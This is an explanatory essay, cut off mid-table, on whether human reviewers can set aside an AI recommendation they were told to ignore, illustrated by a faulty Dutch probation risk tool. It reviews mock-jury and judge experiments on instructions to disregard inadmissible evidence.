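# Can human overseers disregard an AI recommendation they were told to ignore?

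## What it means to disregard an AI recommendation, and how it can be measured

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's output before a decision is made. This person, usually called a reviewer or human overseer, may reject the output, and an AI system used this way is advisory-only. The arrangement assumes that people can disregard a recommendation they have seen when there is reason to. Courts have made the same assumption for much longer, as judges regularly order jurors to ignore something they have just heard. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s.

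A recent Dutch case shows where the assumption matters. Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, a tool that estimates a person's chance of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). The national Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, found that the software had swapped the formulas for detainees and non-detainees. It therefore rated detainees' risk too low and everyone else's too high, as the justice ministry told parliament in a letter, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The Inspectorate estimated that correct software would have put about 21% of cases in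 a different risk category for general reoffending, and about 6% for violent reoffending. Two of the inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, might also be discriminatory. The probation service paused the tool on 12 February 2026.

Suppose an officer was halfway through writing an advice when the fault came to light. She had already seen "high risk" on the screen for a suspect who lived at home. Her manager told her to ignore the score and finish the advice as though the score had never appeared. The ministry did not report any such order.

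His reason for telling her to ignore the score matters. The swapped formulas made the score wrong, so she loses little by ignoring it for that reason. But the neighbourhood variable does correlate with reoffending, so ignoring the score because of it may mean giving up accurate information for the sake of fairness. Van Bruggen (2026), answering for the government as state secretary in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’*, conceded that ignoring such factors could make an estimate less realistic. The law makes a similar distinction within inadmissible evidence, which is information that a judge or jury may not use in reaching a decision. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) explains that some rules exclude evidence that would mislead, while others exclude good evidence to protect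 something else, such as confidentiality between lawyer and client.

### Four tasks that look alike

The officer has received an *instruction to disregard*, an order to decide as if she had never seen a piece of information. She normally works under a different rule. Reclassering Nederland's *Netherlands probation service*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes algorithms as tools that assist probation workers, who always make the decision themselves. This is *free weighing*, in which she looks at the score and gives it whatever weight it seems to deserve. Under that rule, it is not a mistake to let the score change her mind. Most experiments with AI advice ask people to weigh it freely, so a finding that they rely on it too much or too little does not show whether they could have ignored it if told to.

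*Discounting* a recommendation means giving it less weight, not ignoring it. A manager who warns staff that a tool is often wrong wants them to discount its recommendations. Sklansky's review of research on jury instructions, *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), left out studies of such warnings. In one of those studies, mock jurors gave a lie-detector test less weight after hearing that it was only 80% accurate. That is about the right response to a warning, but it would be a partial failure if the jurors had been told to ignore the test.

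Another instruction is *use for one purpose only*, which lawyers call a limiting instruction. Jurors may use a defendant's earlier conviction to judge whether he is a truthful witness, but not whether he committed this crime. A probation service could similarly let officers use a score to choose which files get a second reader, but not to form their advice. Officers would then have to consider the score for one question and disregard it for the other.

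People easily confuse these tasks. "The score is only advisory" describes free weighing, in which the score can still influence every decision, so it is not evidence that a faulty score did no harm.

### The never-exposed standard

An officer fully disregards a score if, after seeing it, she makes the decision she would have made without it. Nobody can observe this in a single officer, because she cannot both see the score and not see it. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security faced this problem when it told parliament that it could not establish whether the faulty scores had changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards.

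Experimenters avoid the problem by comparing groups. They give many people the same case and randomly choose which version each person reads, a procedure called *random assignment*. With enough people, the groups will be about equally strict and experienced, so a clear difference in their decisions must come from the version they read. The baseline is the *never-exposed group*, whose members decide the same case without seeing the information.

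Studies also need a second comparison group, made up of people who see the information and get no instruction about it. Sklansky explains that comparing instructed people with those who never saw the information tests whether the instruction works perfectly, while comparing them with this second group tests whether it works at all. He likens a study without the second group to a drug trial that compares treated patients with people who were never ill. Some of the best-known experiments have only one of the two groups, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

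Sklansky also thinks that critics of jury instructions set the bar too high. He argues that judges ask jurors not to use a piece of evidence, which is easier than forgetting it, and that everything else in a trial is imperfect too. He therefore asks whether the leftover influence adds noticeably to the errors that trials make anyway. This is a reasonable argument about how much leftover influence to tolerate, but researchers have to measure that influence before calling it small, using the never-exposed group as the baseline.

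### Remaining influence

With all three groups in hand, one number expresses how much of the information's effect survives the instruction:

**remaining influence = (told to ignore − never exposed) ÷ (exposed without instruction − never exposed)**

In an invented example, reviewers decide on applications for a benefit, and the AI system recommends approving every application in the test. Reviewers approve 40% of applications without the AI and 70% when they see its recommendation and may use it freely, so the recommendation adds 30 percentage points. Reviewers who see it but are told to ignore it approve 58%, which is 18 points more than reviewers who never saw it. So 60% of the recommendation's effect (18/30) remains despite the instruction.

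If the last group had approved 40%, remaining influence would be 0%, which is full disregard. At 70% it would be 100%, meaning the instruction had no effect. The result can also fall outside that range. If the group approved 76%, remaining influence would be 120%. This is *backfire*, where the instruction increases the information's influence. If they approved only 34%, the figure would be −20%. This is *overcorrection*, where people compensate so much for the information that their decisions shift in the opposite direction from it, relative to the never-exposed group. An applicant the AI had favoured would then do worse than if no AI had been involved.

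Real experiments have produced very different values on this scale. Wistrich and colleagues review three that had all or nearly all the groups the formula needs. In 1994 Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt had students rate how nice a teaching assistant was, after some of them had heard unflattering gossip about her from a person secretly working for the researchers. That person then told some students to forget the gossip, saying she should not have repeated it, and told others that she had been thinking of somebody else. The other two experiments used *mock juries*, in which volunteers, often students, read or hear an invented trial and give a verdict as if they were jurors. The last column below shows the values we get by applying the formula to the published figures.

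| What people had to ignore | Never exposed | Exposed, no instruction | Told to ignore | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip the speaker "should not have told" (niceness, 1 to 10) | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 95% |
| The same gossip, about the wrong person | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 45% |
| Phone recording made illegally (guilty verdicts) | 24% | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| The same recording, too unclear to make out | 24% | 79% | 24% | 0% |
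| Defendant's insurance (average damages) | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 | 325% |

In the first two experiments, people found it easier to disregard information that was wrong or worthless than information that was merely off limits. By the same pattern, the Dutch officer would find it easier to disregard a recommendation after hearing that "the formulas were swapped" than after hearing that "the neighbourhood score may be unlawful". The 0% may have little to do with the order to ignore the recording, though. Jurors who hear that nobody can make it out may simply agree that it is worthless and discount it fully for that reason.

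The 325% figure rests on little evidence. The experiment, which Dale Broeder reported in 1959, had only thirty juries. Mentioning the defendant's insurance raised awards by only $4,000 when nobody objected, so the formula divides by a small and uncertain number. The baseline juries were also not strictly unexposed, since they heard that the defendant had *no* insurance. The direction of the result suggests backfire, but I would not rely on its size.

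A group of reviewers can also average 0% when hardly anyone decided as they would have without the AI, because half defied the instruction and the other half overcorrected.

Many studies report an *odds ratio* instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the invented example, the odds of approval are 40 to 60 (0.67) in the never-exposed group and 58 to 42 (1.38) among reviewers told to ignore the AI. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 2.1. A value of 1 would mean no difference. Approvals rose by a little under half, even though the odds of approval roughly doubled. The share of the original effect that remains cannot be calculated from the odds ratio alone.

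### Why sincerity and disagreement prove little

Asking the officer whether the score influenced her would be much easier, but her answer may be honest and still wrong. Wistrich and colleagues point out that people often do not notice how a piece of information has changed their judgement, because it changes how they read everything else. For example, after seeing "high risk", the officer might go back to her notes and see a missed appointment as part of a pattern, when she had earlier put it down to carelessness. She might then cite the appointment in her advice without mentioning the score, and believe she had ignored it.

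*Anchoring* is the influence of a number or answer already seen on a later estimate, and it does not depend on the number making sense. In an experiment from the 1980s, people gave higher estimates of the average daytime temperature in San Francisco if the researchers had first asked them whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit, though none of them can have thought that figure was good advice. *Automation bias* is a separate problem, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It can affect a decision before anyone tells the overseer to ignore the output. If an officer skipped a phone call to the suspect's employer because the score seemed to settle the matter, ignoring the score later will not supply the information the officer missed.

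A high rate of disagreement with the AI does not show that reviewers disregarded it, even though the rate is based on what they did. In the invented example, reviewers told to ignore the AI rejected 42% of the applications it recommended approving, and a manager who saw only that figure might call them independent. But they would have rejected 60% of those applications without the AI, so its recommendations still influenced them. Frequent agreement does not show influence either, since a reviewer and the AI may both have read the same files correctly.

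Records of real work raise the same difficulty. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers passed over mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score differed from their own decision, they explained the difference away, for instance by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past, and they seldom changed the decision. They were free to weigh the scores as they chose, and the scores evidently had limited influence. But a group that argues about why a score is wrong is still considering it, and without a comparison group that never saw the scores, we can't tell how the discussions would have gone without them.

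### Why the best evidence comes from courts

Explicit instructions to disregard one identifiable item are mostly absent from AI workplaces but familiar in American trials. For example, when a witness says something inadmissible, the judge tells the jury to ignore it. Researchers can therefore write two versions of a trial that are identical except that one includes the inadmissible item. Sklansky found 33 published mock-jury studies of instructions either to ignore evidence or to limit its use.

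Jurors told to disregard evidence are an imperfect comparison for people reviewing AI recommendations. A juror hears the forbidden item as one piece of evidence among many and still has to work out a verdict, whereas a risk score already answers part of the reviewer's question. A juror also sits on one case, while a probation officer may see scores every week for years and could become more dependent on them or more sceptical. Rules on human oversight of AI mostly describe a power to reject an output, which is closer to letting reviewers weigh it freely than to a judge's instruction to disregard evidence. Still, the question has been tested most directly in courts, where the law has long presumed that jurors follow the judge's instructions.

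## Mock-jury experiments on evidence that jurors were told to ignore

American courts presume that jurors follow a judge's instructions, including an instruction to disregard evidence. Few judges defend the presumption as an accurate account of how jurors think. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), in a passage Sklansky quotes, the US Supreme Court described it as a pragmatic rule that rests less on certainty about its truth than on its being a "reasonable practical accommodation" between the interests of the state and the defendant. If a witness blurts out something inadmissible, an instruction to ignore it takes a few seconds, whereas a judge who doesn't trust the jurors to follow that instruction has to declare a mistrial and begin again with new ones.

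Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara note in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* that appeals courts repeatedly accept an instruction to disregard as a sufficient remedy. In *Greer v. Miller*, also from 1987, a prosecutor asked a defendant why he had stayed silent after his arrest, a question the law does not allow. The trial judge upheld an objection and told the jurors to disregard any question to which he had upheld one. Hougham (2011) recounts in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* that an appeals court thought this too weak to repair the damage, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Appeals judges have the same difficulty as the Dutch ministry, because nobody reran the trial without the forbidden question. Depending on the case, they ask whether the error affected the actual jury or whether a reasonable jury would have convicted without it.

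Some eminent judges thought it absurd to presume that jurors follow such instructions. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1932 that limiting instructions demand of jurors "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else", though he accepted them as a practical necessity. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court called the idea that instructions can cure prejudice "unmitigated fiction", and said every practising lawyer knew it. Lawyers have quoted both remarks ever since, though neither judge had experimental evidence to draw on.

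The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruton v. United States* (1968) is the best-known exception to the presumption that jurors follow instructions. A jury tried Bruton and a man named Evans together for armed postal robbery. Evans did not testify, but a postal inspector told the jury that Evans had confessed and named Bruton as his partner. The judge told the jurors to use the confession against Evans but disregard it when they considered Bruton. They convicted both men. The Supreme Court overturned Bruton's conviction, partly because he had no chance to question Evans. It reasoned that in some situations the risk that jurors "will not, or cannot, follow instructions" is too great, and the consequences of failure too serious for the defendant, to rely on instructions. The Court repeated those words the same year when it extended the rule to people convicted before *Bruton*.

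Justice Byron White argued in dissent that people often hear a supposed fact and then disregard it because they have good grounds to doubt it. They do, but this is discounting weak evidence, not ignoring evidence they believe. A juror who suspects Evans of spreading the blame needs no instruction to distrust him, but the instruction is hard to follow for a juror who finds the confession convincing.

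The exception has stayed narrow. In *Richardson v. Marsh*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend it to a confession edited to leave out the other defendant, citing the heavy burden a broader rule would impose. Courts still apply its central rule. In 2025, Criminal Legal News reported that a federal appeals court had ruled for a prisoner whose trial judge had read the jury the full charges to which an alleged accomplice had pleaded guilty. Apart from such cases and those involving involuntary confessions, which the Supreme Court had dealt with in 1964, judges decide case by case whether an instruction was enough.

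### How a mock-jury experiment works

Researchers often adjust the other evidence in their fictional trial beforehand until the case is nearly even, so that one extra item can change the verdict. In the most important version, a witness gives inadmissible testimony, a lawyer objects, and the judge sustains the objection and tells the jury to disregard the testimony. Jurors then give a verdict, usually alone, and often rate their confidence in it.

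Wilson, Spellman and York (2014), in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, ran an unusually complete experiment of this kind with 225 students at the University of Virginia. The defendant was accused of hiring someone to kill a pregnant woman to avoid paying child support. While testifying, he let slip that he had tried to warn her, although he had earlier said he had not been in contact with her for months. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of five versions of the case.

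| What the jurors experienced | Guilty verdicts | Certainty of guilt (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard the remark | 16% | 3.6 |
| Heard it, no objection | 42% | 5.2 |
| Heard it, objection upheld, told to ignore it | 22% | 4.5 |
| Heard it, objection overruled | 51% | 5.5 |
| Heard it, then 30 seconds of blank tape | 24% | 4.3 |

Applying the formula from the previous section to the first three rows gives a remaining influence of 23% for verdicts and 56% for the same people's certainty ratings. A verdict allows only two answers, so a juror can become much more suspicious and still vote to acquit. The verdict figure is also uncertain. With about 45 students in each group, the gap between 16% and 22% amounts to three people, and the researchers could not distinguish it from chance, although they could distinguish the gap in certainty. A reader who saw only the verdicts might therefore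 conclude that the instruction worked, even though more than half of the influence on certainty remained.

In the last row, the tape seemed to malfunction just after the remark and nobody told the jurors to ignore anything, yet guilty verdicts fell almost as far as they did under the judge's instruction. Wilson and colleagues think the interruption distracted people from the remark. In a second experiment, with a different trial, a 10-second gap and 309 usable participants, guilty verdicts fell only from 55% to 49%, which could easily be chance. The first result is still a reason not to credit the whole of any drop to the words of an instruction, since an instruction also interrupts the trial.

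### Evidence that jurors ignored, and evidence that they did not

Sue, Smith and Caldwell published one of the early modern experiments in 1973, on wiretap evidence that a judge had ruled inadmissible. According to Sklansky, the instruction to ignore the evidence did not eliminate its effect. Wilson and colleagues go further and list the experiment among those in which an instruction magnified the effect. A later unpublished attempt did not reproduce the original result, so the experiment is weak support for either claim. Reviews that cite it as settled have overstated how much researchers agree.

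Jurors' ability to ignore evidence can depend on which side it favors. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), 288 junior-college students watched a videotaped robbery and murder trial that included inadmissible evidence of guilt, inadmissible evidence of innocence, or neither. They gave individual verdicts and then deliberated in groups of six. Compared with students who heard neither, those who heard the evidence of innocence convicted less often, but those who heard the evidence of guilt did not convict significantly more often.

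This result does not quite show that jurors disregarded the prosecution's evidence but failed to disregard the defence's, because none of the three versions let jurors use the evidence freely. The evidence of guilt might have changed few verdicts even if jurors had been allowed to use it. Thompson and colleagues could not explain the asymmetry. It also made no difference whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the need for an accurate verdict.

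Jurors who had heard the forbidden evidence of guilt thought it had influenced them, and jurors who had heard the forbidden evidence of innocence thought it had not, but almost the exact reverse was true. So if the probation officer were asked whether the score affected her advice, she might wrongly say yes or wrongly say no. More reassuringly, the forbidden evidence did not change how strong jurors thought the admissible evidence was, so the experiment showed no sign of the colouring effect, in which one item changes the meaning of all the others.

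Some evidence is also easier to ignore because it is dull. In two experiments, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009, *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*) played people an audio recording of a theft trial. The prosecution testimony contained either neutral details or unusual ones, which were unusual in content in the first experiment and in form in the second. The judge either admitted the testimony or ruled it inadmissible. In both experiments, jurors managed to ignore the neutral testimony when told to. Jurors told to ignore the unusual testimony leaned more towards conviction than both the control group and the jurors told to ignore the neutral version.

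If this carries over to AI, a reviewer should find a middling score easier to ignore than a startling one or an explanation with one vivid detail. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments judged a score. If true, it would be awkward, because startling outputs often prompt a manager to step in.

Jurors also differ in how well they follow instructions to ignore evidence. In *Conviction proneness and the authoritarian juror*, Werner, Kagehiro and Strube (1982) tested 120 students for authoritarian attitudes, then asked them for verdicts in a case with wiretap evidence. The authoritarian jurors did not follow an instruction to disregard evidence for the prosecution. The researchers attributed this to a bias for or against defendants, and rejected the idea that authoritarian people are less able to disregard evidence. A group average can therefore hide a minority who had little wish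 to comply.

The most consistent failures involve the limiting instruction on a defendant's earlier convictions, which jurors may use only to judge his truthfulness. In the experiments Sklansky lists, that instruction either had no effect or made matters worse. He thinks much of the blame lies with the rule, which lets jurors use the record only for a question it barely helps answer. Nearly any guilty man would lie in court, whether or not he had a burglary conviction, but an earlier burglary conviction does make a new burglary charge somewhat more believable.

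W. R. Cornish and A. P. Sealy at the London School of Economics reported in 1973 that mock jurors convicted more often when they learned of an earlier conviction for a similar offence, but that a plain instruction to disregard it removed the effect in both a rape case and a theft case. Sklansky found that later authors described the study's result as mixed, as a slight reduction, or as no effect. How much such evidence sways jurors also varies with the trial. In online experiments with 1,432 Americans, Engel, Golder and Rahal's *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* detected no effect of earlier convictions on judgements of guilt, but found a strong effect of a wiretapped confession.

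### Deliberation

Most of these volunteers decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate first. Deliberation might help, because a juror who relies on forbidden evidence has to do so aloud, in front of people who also heard the judge. In a 1983 experiment by Thomas Carretta and Richard Moreland, jurors reminded each other to leave such evidence out, and an instruction to ignore wiretap evidence reduced its use most clearly after discussion. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer found in 1994 that an instruction to ignore police testimony appeared fully effective among jurors who deliberated but only partly effective among those who did not. Kamala London and Narina Nunez similarly found in 2000 that discussion weakened a bias in jurors' individual judgements.

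Kerwin and Shaffer also found that deliberating jurors changed their verdicts in response to the instruction, but not their private beliefs about whether the defendant was guilty. That is acceptable for a court, since a verdict is supposed to depend on whether the admissible evidence proves the charge. The finding suggests that discussion works by restraining what people do with the information, largely without changing what they think.

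Unlike a juror, a reviewer who works through files alone has nobody to remind her that she was told to ignore the AI's score.

### The pooled results

The individual experiments are too small to settle much, and their results vary widely enough to support opposing conclusions. In a meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) statistically pooled 48 studies, with 175 hypothesis tests and 8,474 participants. The studies averaged about 177 participants, usually divided among several groups, which helps explain why individual experiments so often miss modest effects.

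Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and the judge's instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Steblay and colleagues called the remaining effect small but quite robust, and it appeared whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence. According to Sklansky, they had expected worse results, with instructions proving useless and even harmful.

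A "small" leftover effect means a small difference in verdicts between people told to ignore the evidence and people who never saw it. It does not show what share of the original effect survived the instruction, because that also depends on how much the evidence mattered to begin with. Suppose some item of evidence raises convictions by 10 percentage points when jurors may use it, and by 5 points when they are told to ignore it. Five points is a small effect on verdicts, but the remaining influence is 50% of the original.

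Jurors told to ignore evidence favouring the prosecution were less influenced by it when the judge explained that it was unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay (a second-hand report of what somebody said out of court) than when the judge gave no reason or said only that the police had obtained it illegally. This matches the results of Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers's experiment with illegal and inaudible phone recordings, described in the previous section. The evidence also had less influence when the judge repeated at the end of the trial that jurors must disregard everything ruled inadmissible. Deliberation seemed to help, but only four tests measured verdicts after it.

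These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because researchers randomly assigned jurors to instructions within each experiment, but did not randomly assign which experiments had a judge who gave reasons. The trials with a good explanation may also have had weaker evidence or different volunteers. A reason such as "this is unreliable" also gives jurors grounds to discount the evidence, as with the inaudible recording. An organisation can truthfully give that kind of reason when it withdraws a faulty AI score, but not when it withdraws an accurate score because it is unfair.

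Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors gave evidence more weight when a lawyer objected to it and the judge then allowed it, which is relevant to backfire.

### When an instruction backfires

An instruction to ignore evidence can fail without backfiring, that is, without making jurors rely on the evidence more. An experiment can detect backfire only if it includes a group of jurors who were given the evidence but not told to ignore it, and many mock-jury studies lack such a group.

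The standard example is the insurance experiment from the previous section, reported in *The University of Chicago Jury Project* (Broeder, 1959). Awards rose by about a quarter, from $37,000 to $46,000, and the effect of mentioning insurance more than tripled. Hougham exaggerates the result, writing that jurors awarded more than triple the original amount.

Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery's 1977 experiment is more informative because they varied how forcefully the judge spoke. A police officer testified about what he had seen on a stakeout, and the judge ruled the testimony inadmissible. Jurors who heard only the ruling ignored the testimony. Jurors who also heard a strong admonition to disregard it let it influence them, and they reported a greater wish to take it into account. But the lawyer had objected on the bizarre ground that the stakeout did not legally extend to anything the officer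 observed about the defendant. Sklansky doubts that the result applies when the reason for exclusion makes sense.

Wolf and Montgomery's finding fits *reactance*, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. When someone threatens a freedom that a person believes she has, she feels an urge to restore it, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. A juror who believes she is free to consider everything that bears on a defendant's guilt would therefore give evidence more weight after being told to ignore it than she would have without the instruction. Brehm expected the reaction to be stronger when the person values the freedom highly, when the order takes away a large share of her choices, and when the threat is forceful. He expected no reaction if she had no way of regaining the freedom, but a juror always has one because nobody can inspect what she relied on.

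The second explanation, *ironic processes*, comes from Daniel Wegner's research on thought suppression. It assumes that the person wants to obey. To avoid a thought, she looks for other things to think about, while part of her mind checks whether the thought has returned. Checking requires some trace of the thought, which keeps it close to awareness. When she is tired or busy, she gets worse at finding distractions, but the checking continues. When Wegner asked people not to think of a white bear, they thought of one anyway. A juror trying hard not to think about a confession might be reminded of it in the same way.

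Reactance predicts that resentful jurors are at risk of using the evidence, whereas ironic processes predict that conscientious jurors are. Reactance also explains verdicts better, because it is a theory about giving the evidence more weight. Ironic processes explain only why the evidence keeps coming to mind. A juror who kept thinking about the confession could still judge whether the other evidence was enough, though this would be harder and she might not notice when the confession influenced her.

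One result is hard to reconcile with either theory. In an experiment by Linda Demaine published in 2008, some jurors heard a short order to disregard the witness's last answer, and others heard a longer one telling them to put the testimony out of their minds as though it had never existed. Both theories predict that the longer order, by dwelling on the evidence, would provoke more resistance and more unwanted thoughts. Hougham reports that jurors were better at disregarding the testimony after the long order, while those who heard the short one behaved more like people allowed to use the evidence.

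Wilson and colleagues suspect that some of the harm comes from the objection itself, before the judge responds. A lawyer who objects to an answer signals to the jury that it matters. In their first experiment, 51% of jurors convicted after an overruled objection, compared with 42% when nobody objected. In the second, the figures were 63% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically reliable on its own, but both are in the same direction as the pooled finding that contested evidence gains weight. In the insurance experiment, too, the objection may have had an effect. The juries that awarded $37,000 heard no objection, while those that awarded $46,000 heard both an objection and an instruction, so it is unclear which of the two raised the award.

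Sklansky lists 33 published experiments, including some on limiting instructions, with a one-line summary of each result. Five summaries describe backfire, in Broeder's experiment, Wolf and Montgomery's, and three others from 1978, 1987 and 1994. About fifteen report that jurors complied at least partly or under some conditions, and a dozen report that the instruction failed or left an effect behind. In the remaining experiment, on news coverage before a trial, convictions were slightly less common when jurors read the coverage and were told to disregard it. This count is crude because it gives a thirty-jury study the same weight as a large one and misses backfire that the researchers had no way to detect. Even so, partial success looks considerably more common than backfire, and the pooled data support this. Backfire is possible under some conditions, particularly when a forceful order is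 given for a poor reason, but the evidence does not justify expecting it every time.

Researchers have studied overcorrection much less. The psychologists Schul and Goren reported in 1997 that people told to ignore strong evidence of guilt judged the defendant less guilty than people told to ignore weak evidence. They suggested that jurors adjust more for evidence they recognize as strong, and sometimes adjust too much. Showing overcorrection would require a comparison with people who never saw the evidence, and both of these groups saw some. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most damaging evidence always has the most influence after jurors are told to ignore it.

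### The case for imperfect instructions

Sklansky accepts that evidence can still influence jurors who are told to ignore it, but he rejects the conclusion that the instructions are therefore just a ritual. Much of his argument concerns the design of the experiments, including missing comparison groups, the absence of deliberation, and some instructions so badly written that following them would have made no difference. In one bank-robbery case, the judge told jurors to use an earlier conviction only as far as it helped to identify the robber, so a juror who reasoned "he has done this before, so it was probably him" would have been following the instruction.

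He also finds researchers treating the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction did nothing, when the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to reports that an instruction worked. Many reports that jurors "followed" an instruction mean only that their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of jurors who were never exposed to the evidence. That can be weak evidence that the instruction worked, as the three students in Wilson's experiment show.

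His next point, which is harder to check, is that psychologists in this field have tended to see themselves as correcting naive lawyers, and so were more willing to publish jurors' failures than their successes. He notes that results favourable to jurors are more common in research on news coverage before trials, where courts doubt jurors and some psychologists wanted to defend a free press. This is suggestive, but he has no count of unpublished studies. Steblay and colleagues calculated how many null results would cancel their findings, and the numbers were large enough that the effect is unlikely to be spurious. The calculation does not measure how much selective publication may have distorted the size of the effect.

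Sklansky proposes that if instructions work only sometimes, courts should treat them as requests. The judge should give reasons for the request and not count on jurors complying. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely they are to comply and how much it matters if they don't. With ordinary hearsay, the worry is that jurors will trust a second-hand report too much, so greatly reducing its influence may be enough. With a coerced confession, or evidence likely to appeal to racial prejudice, a court may not want to accept any remaining influence, and then it has to start the trial again.

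This is a better way to think about the problem than either the presumption or Jackson's scorn for it. It also separates the two faults in the Dutch probation tool. If a swapped formula has made a score somewhat too high, an instruction that removes most of the score's influence also removes most of the damage. But if the objection is that a suspect's neighbourhood should play no part in his treatment, any remaining influence is still objectionable. In that case, the nearest equivalent of a new trial is to give the file to an officer who has never seen the score.

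Sklansky thinks that cynicism about instructions also does harm, because someone who believes that no instruction works has little reason to insist on one that people could follow. His example is Justice Jackson's opinion in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). A prosecutor had asked a defendant's character witnesses whether they had heard of his arrest in 1920 for receiving stolen goods. The judge told the jurors that there was no proof of any arrest, and that they should consider the question only when weighing what the character witnesses had said. But the witnesses had not heard of an arrest, so there was nothing to weigh. Jackson admitted that the jurors probably found the instruction "almost unintelligible" but upheld it, reasoning that other instructions were no clearer.

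### What a simulated trial leaves out

Mock jurors' verdicts have no legal consequences, so mock jurors may not behave as real jurors do. Real jurors might try harder to obey the judge because the consequences are serious, or they might refuse to ignore a convincing confession for the same reason. Sklansky reports that comparisons between mock and real jurors have found no large, consistent differences in how they reason. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle the matter for instructions to disregard. Part of the question there is whether people are willing to set aside something they believe when a dangerous defendant might go free, and a student earning course credit hardly faces that choice.

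The experiments also don't show whether forbidden evidence would influence jurors more or less in a longer trial. Thompson's volunteers spent two hours on the whole exercise, so the forbidden evidence was recent and made up a noticeable part of what they had heard. In a trial that lasts weeks, one improper answer may fade among hundreds of proper ones, or it may have longer to influence a juror's view of the case before anyone mentions it again.

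The use of toss-up cases causes a different distortion. Researchers need them because one item of evidence cannot change many verdicts in a case that is already decided. But in many real trials, the other evidence is overwhelming or the forbidden item repeats what the jury already knew. The experiments therefore measure how much an item can matter in a close case, not how many actual verdicts it changes. Similarly, a reviewer's decisions on easy files may be the same whether the reviewer sees the AI score, does not see it, or is told to ignore it.

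Reid Hastie and colleagues found that mock juries appeared to follow instructions to disregard evidence, but cautioned that jurors may behave unusually well when they know social scientists are observing them.

Evidence from real jury rooms is scarce because deliberations are normally secret, but Shari Diamond and colleagues obtained videotapes of deliberations in fifty Arizona civil trials. They had expected to see jurors struggling with the mental gymnastics that Judge Learned Hand said limiting instructions require. They did not, mainly because few of the trials included such instructions, and the instructions seldom concerned anything important. Instructions about insurance appeared only partly effective. Jurors also speculated about insurance in trials where nobody had mentioned it, so people who have never seen a piece of information may still reason from a guess about it.

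## Experiments with judges who saw inadmissible information

Jurors are amateurs who decide one case, whereas many people who oversee AI systems are trained professionals, like the Dutch probation officer. Their closest counterpart in court is the judge. Judges often have to look at evidence before ruling it inadmissible, and if there is no jury, the same judge then decides the case. American law presumes that judges can disregard such evidence. Wistrich and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's remark in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981) that judges routinely hear inadmissible evidence "that they are presumed to ignore". Legal systems in continental Europe rely even more on judges. According to *Judges Versus Jurors* (2020), they leave fact-finding almost entirely to judges and let them hear evidence about a person's character that American courts often keep from juries.

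Judges may be better than jurors at disregarding inadmissible information. They know why the rules exist, so they have less cause to resent them, and they have years of practice at separating what counts from what doesn't. But they also see far more inadmissible material than jurors do, and they usually decide alone. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges overestimate their own abilities and that their supposed cognitive superiority is exaggerated at best.

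### The same case for judges and jurors

Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, tested judges and members of the public on the same invented lawsuit over a faulty product. The inadmissible evidence was that the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident. As Vidmar (2011) describes it in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, the experiment had all three groups needed to measure remaining influence.

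The inadmissible item shifted the decisions of both judges and laypeople, and the instruction to disregard it had no detectable effect on either group. This suggests that the item kept close to 100% of its influence on both, although an experiment can easily miss a small benefit from an instruction.

Wistrich and colleagues regard this result as helpful but preliminary. It concerned one kind of evidence, and the participants learned that a judge previously assigned to the case had excluded it. Judges might resent being bound by a colleague's ruling, much as some jurors seem to resent a judge's order. Wistrich and colleagues therefore let the judges in most of their own experiments rule on the evidence themselves.

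### Seven cases, 265 judges

The participants were 265 sitting judges at five training conferences, who averaged between 7 and 14 years on the bench. They included state trial judges, federal district judges and federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the pretrial work. The judges filled in anonymous questionnaires, in silence, before a talk on the psychology of judging. Most of the local bench took part at two of the conferences, so the sample was not limited to judges interested in psychology. Each judge decided some of the seven cases, and the researchers randomly varied whether the inadmissible information appeared.

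| What judges had to ignore | What they decided | Never exposed | Saw it and had to ignore it | Judges in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean damages (median) | $1,396,000 ($600,000) | $612,000 ($500,000) | 47 and 53 |
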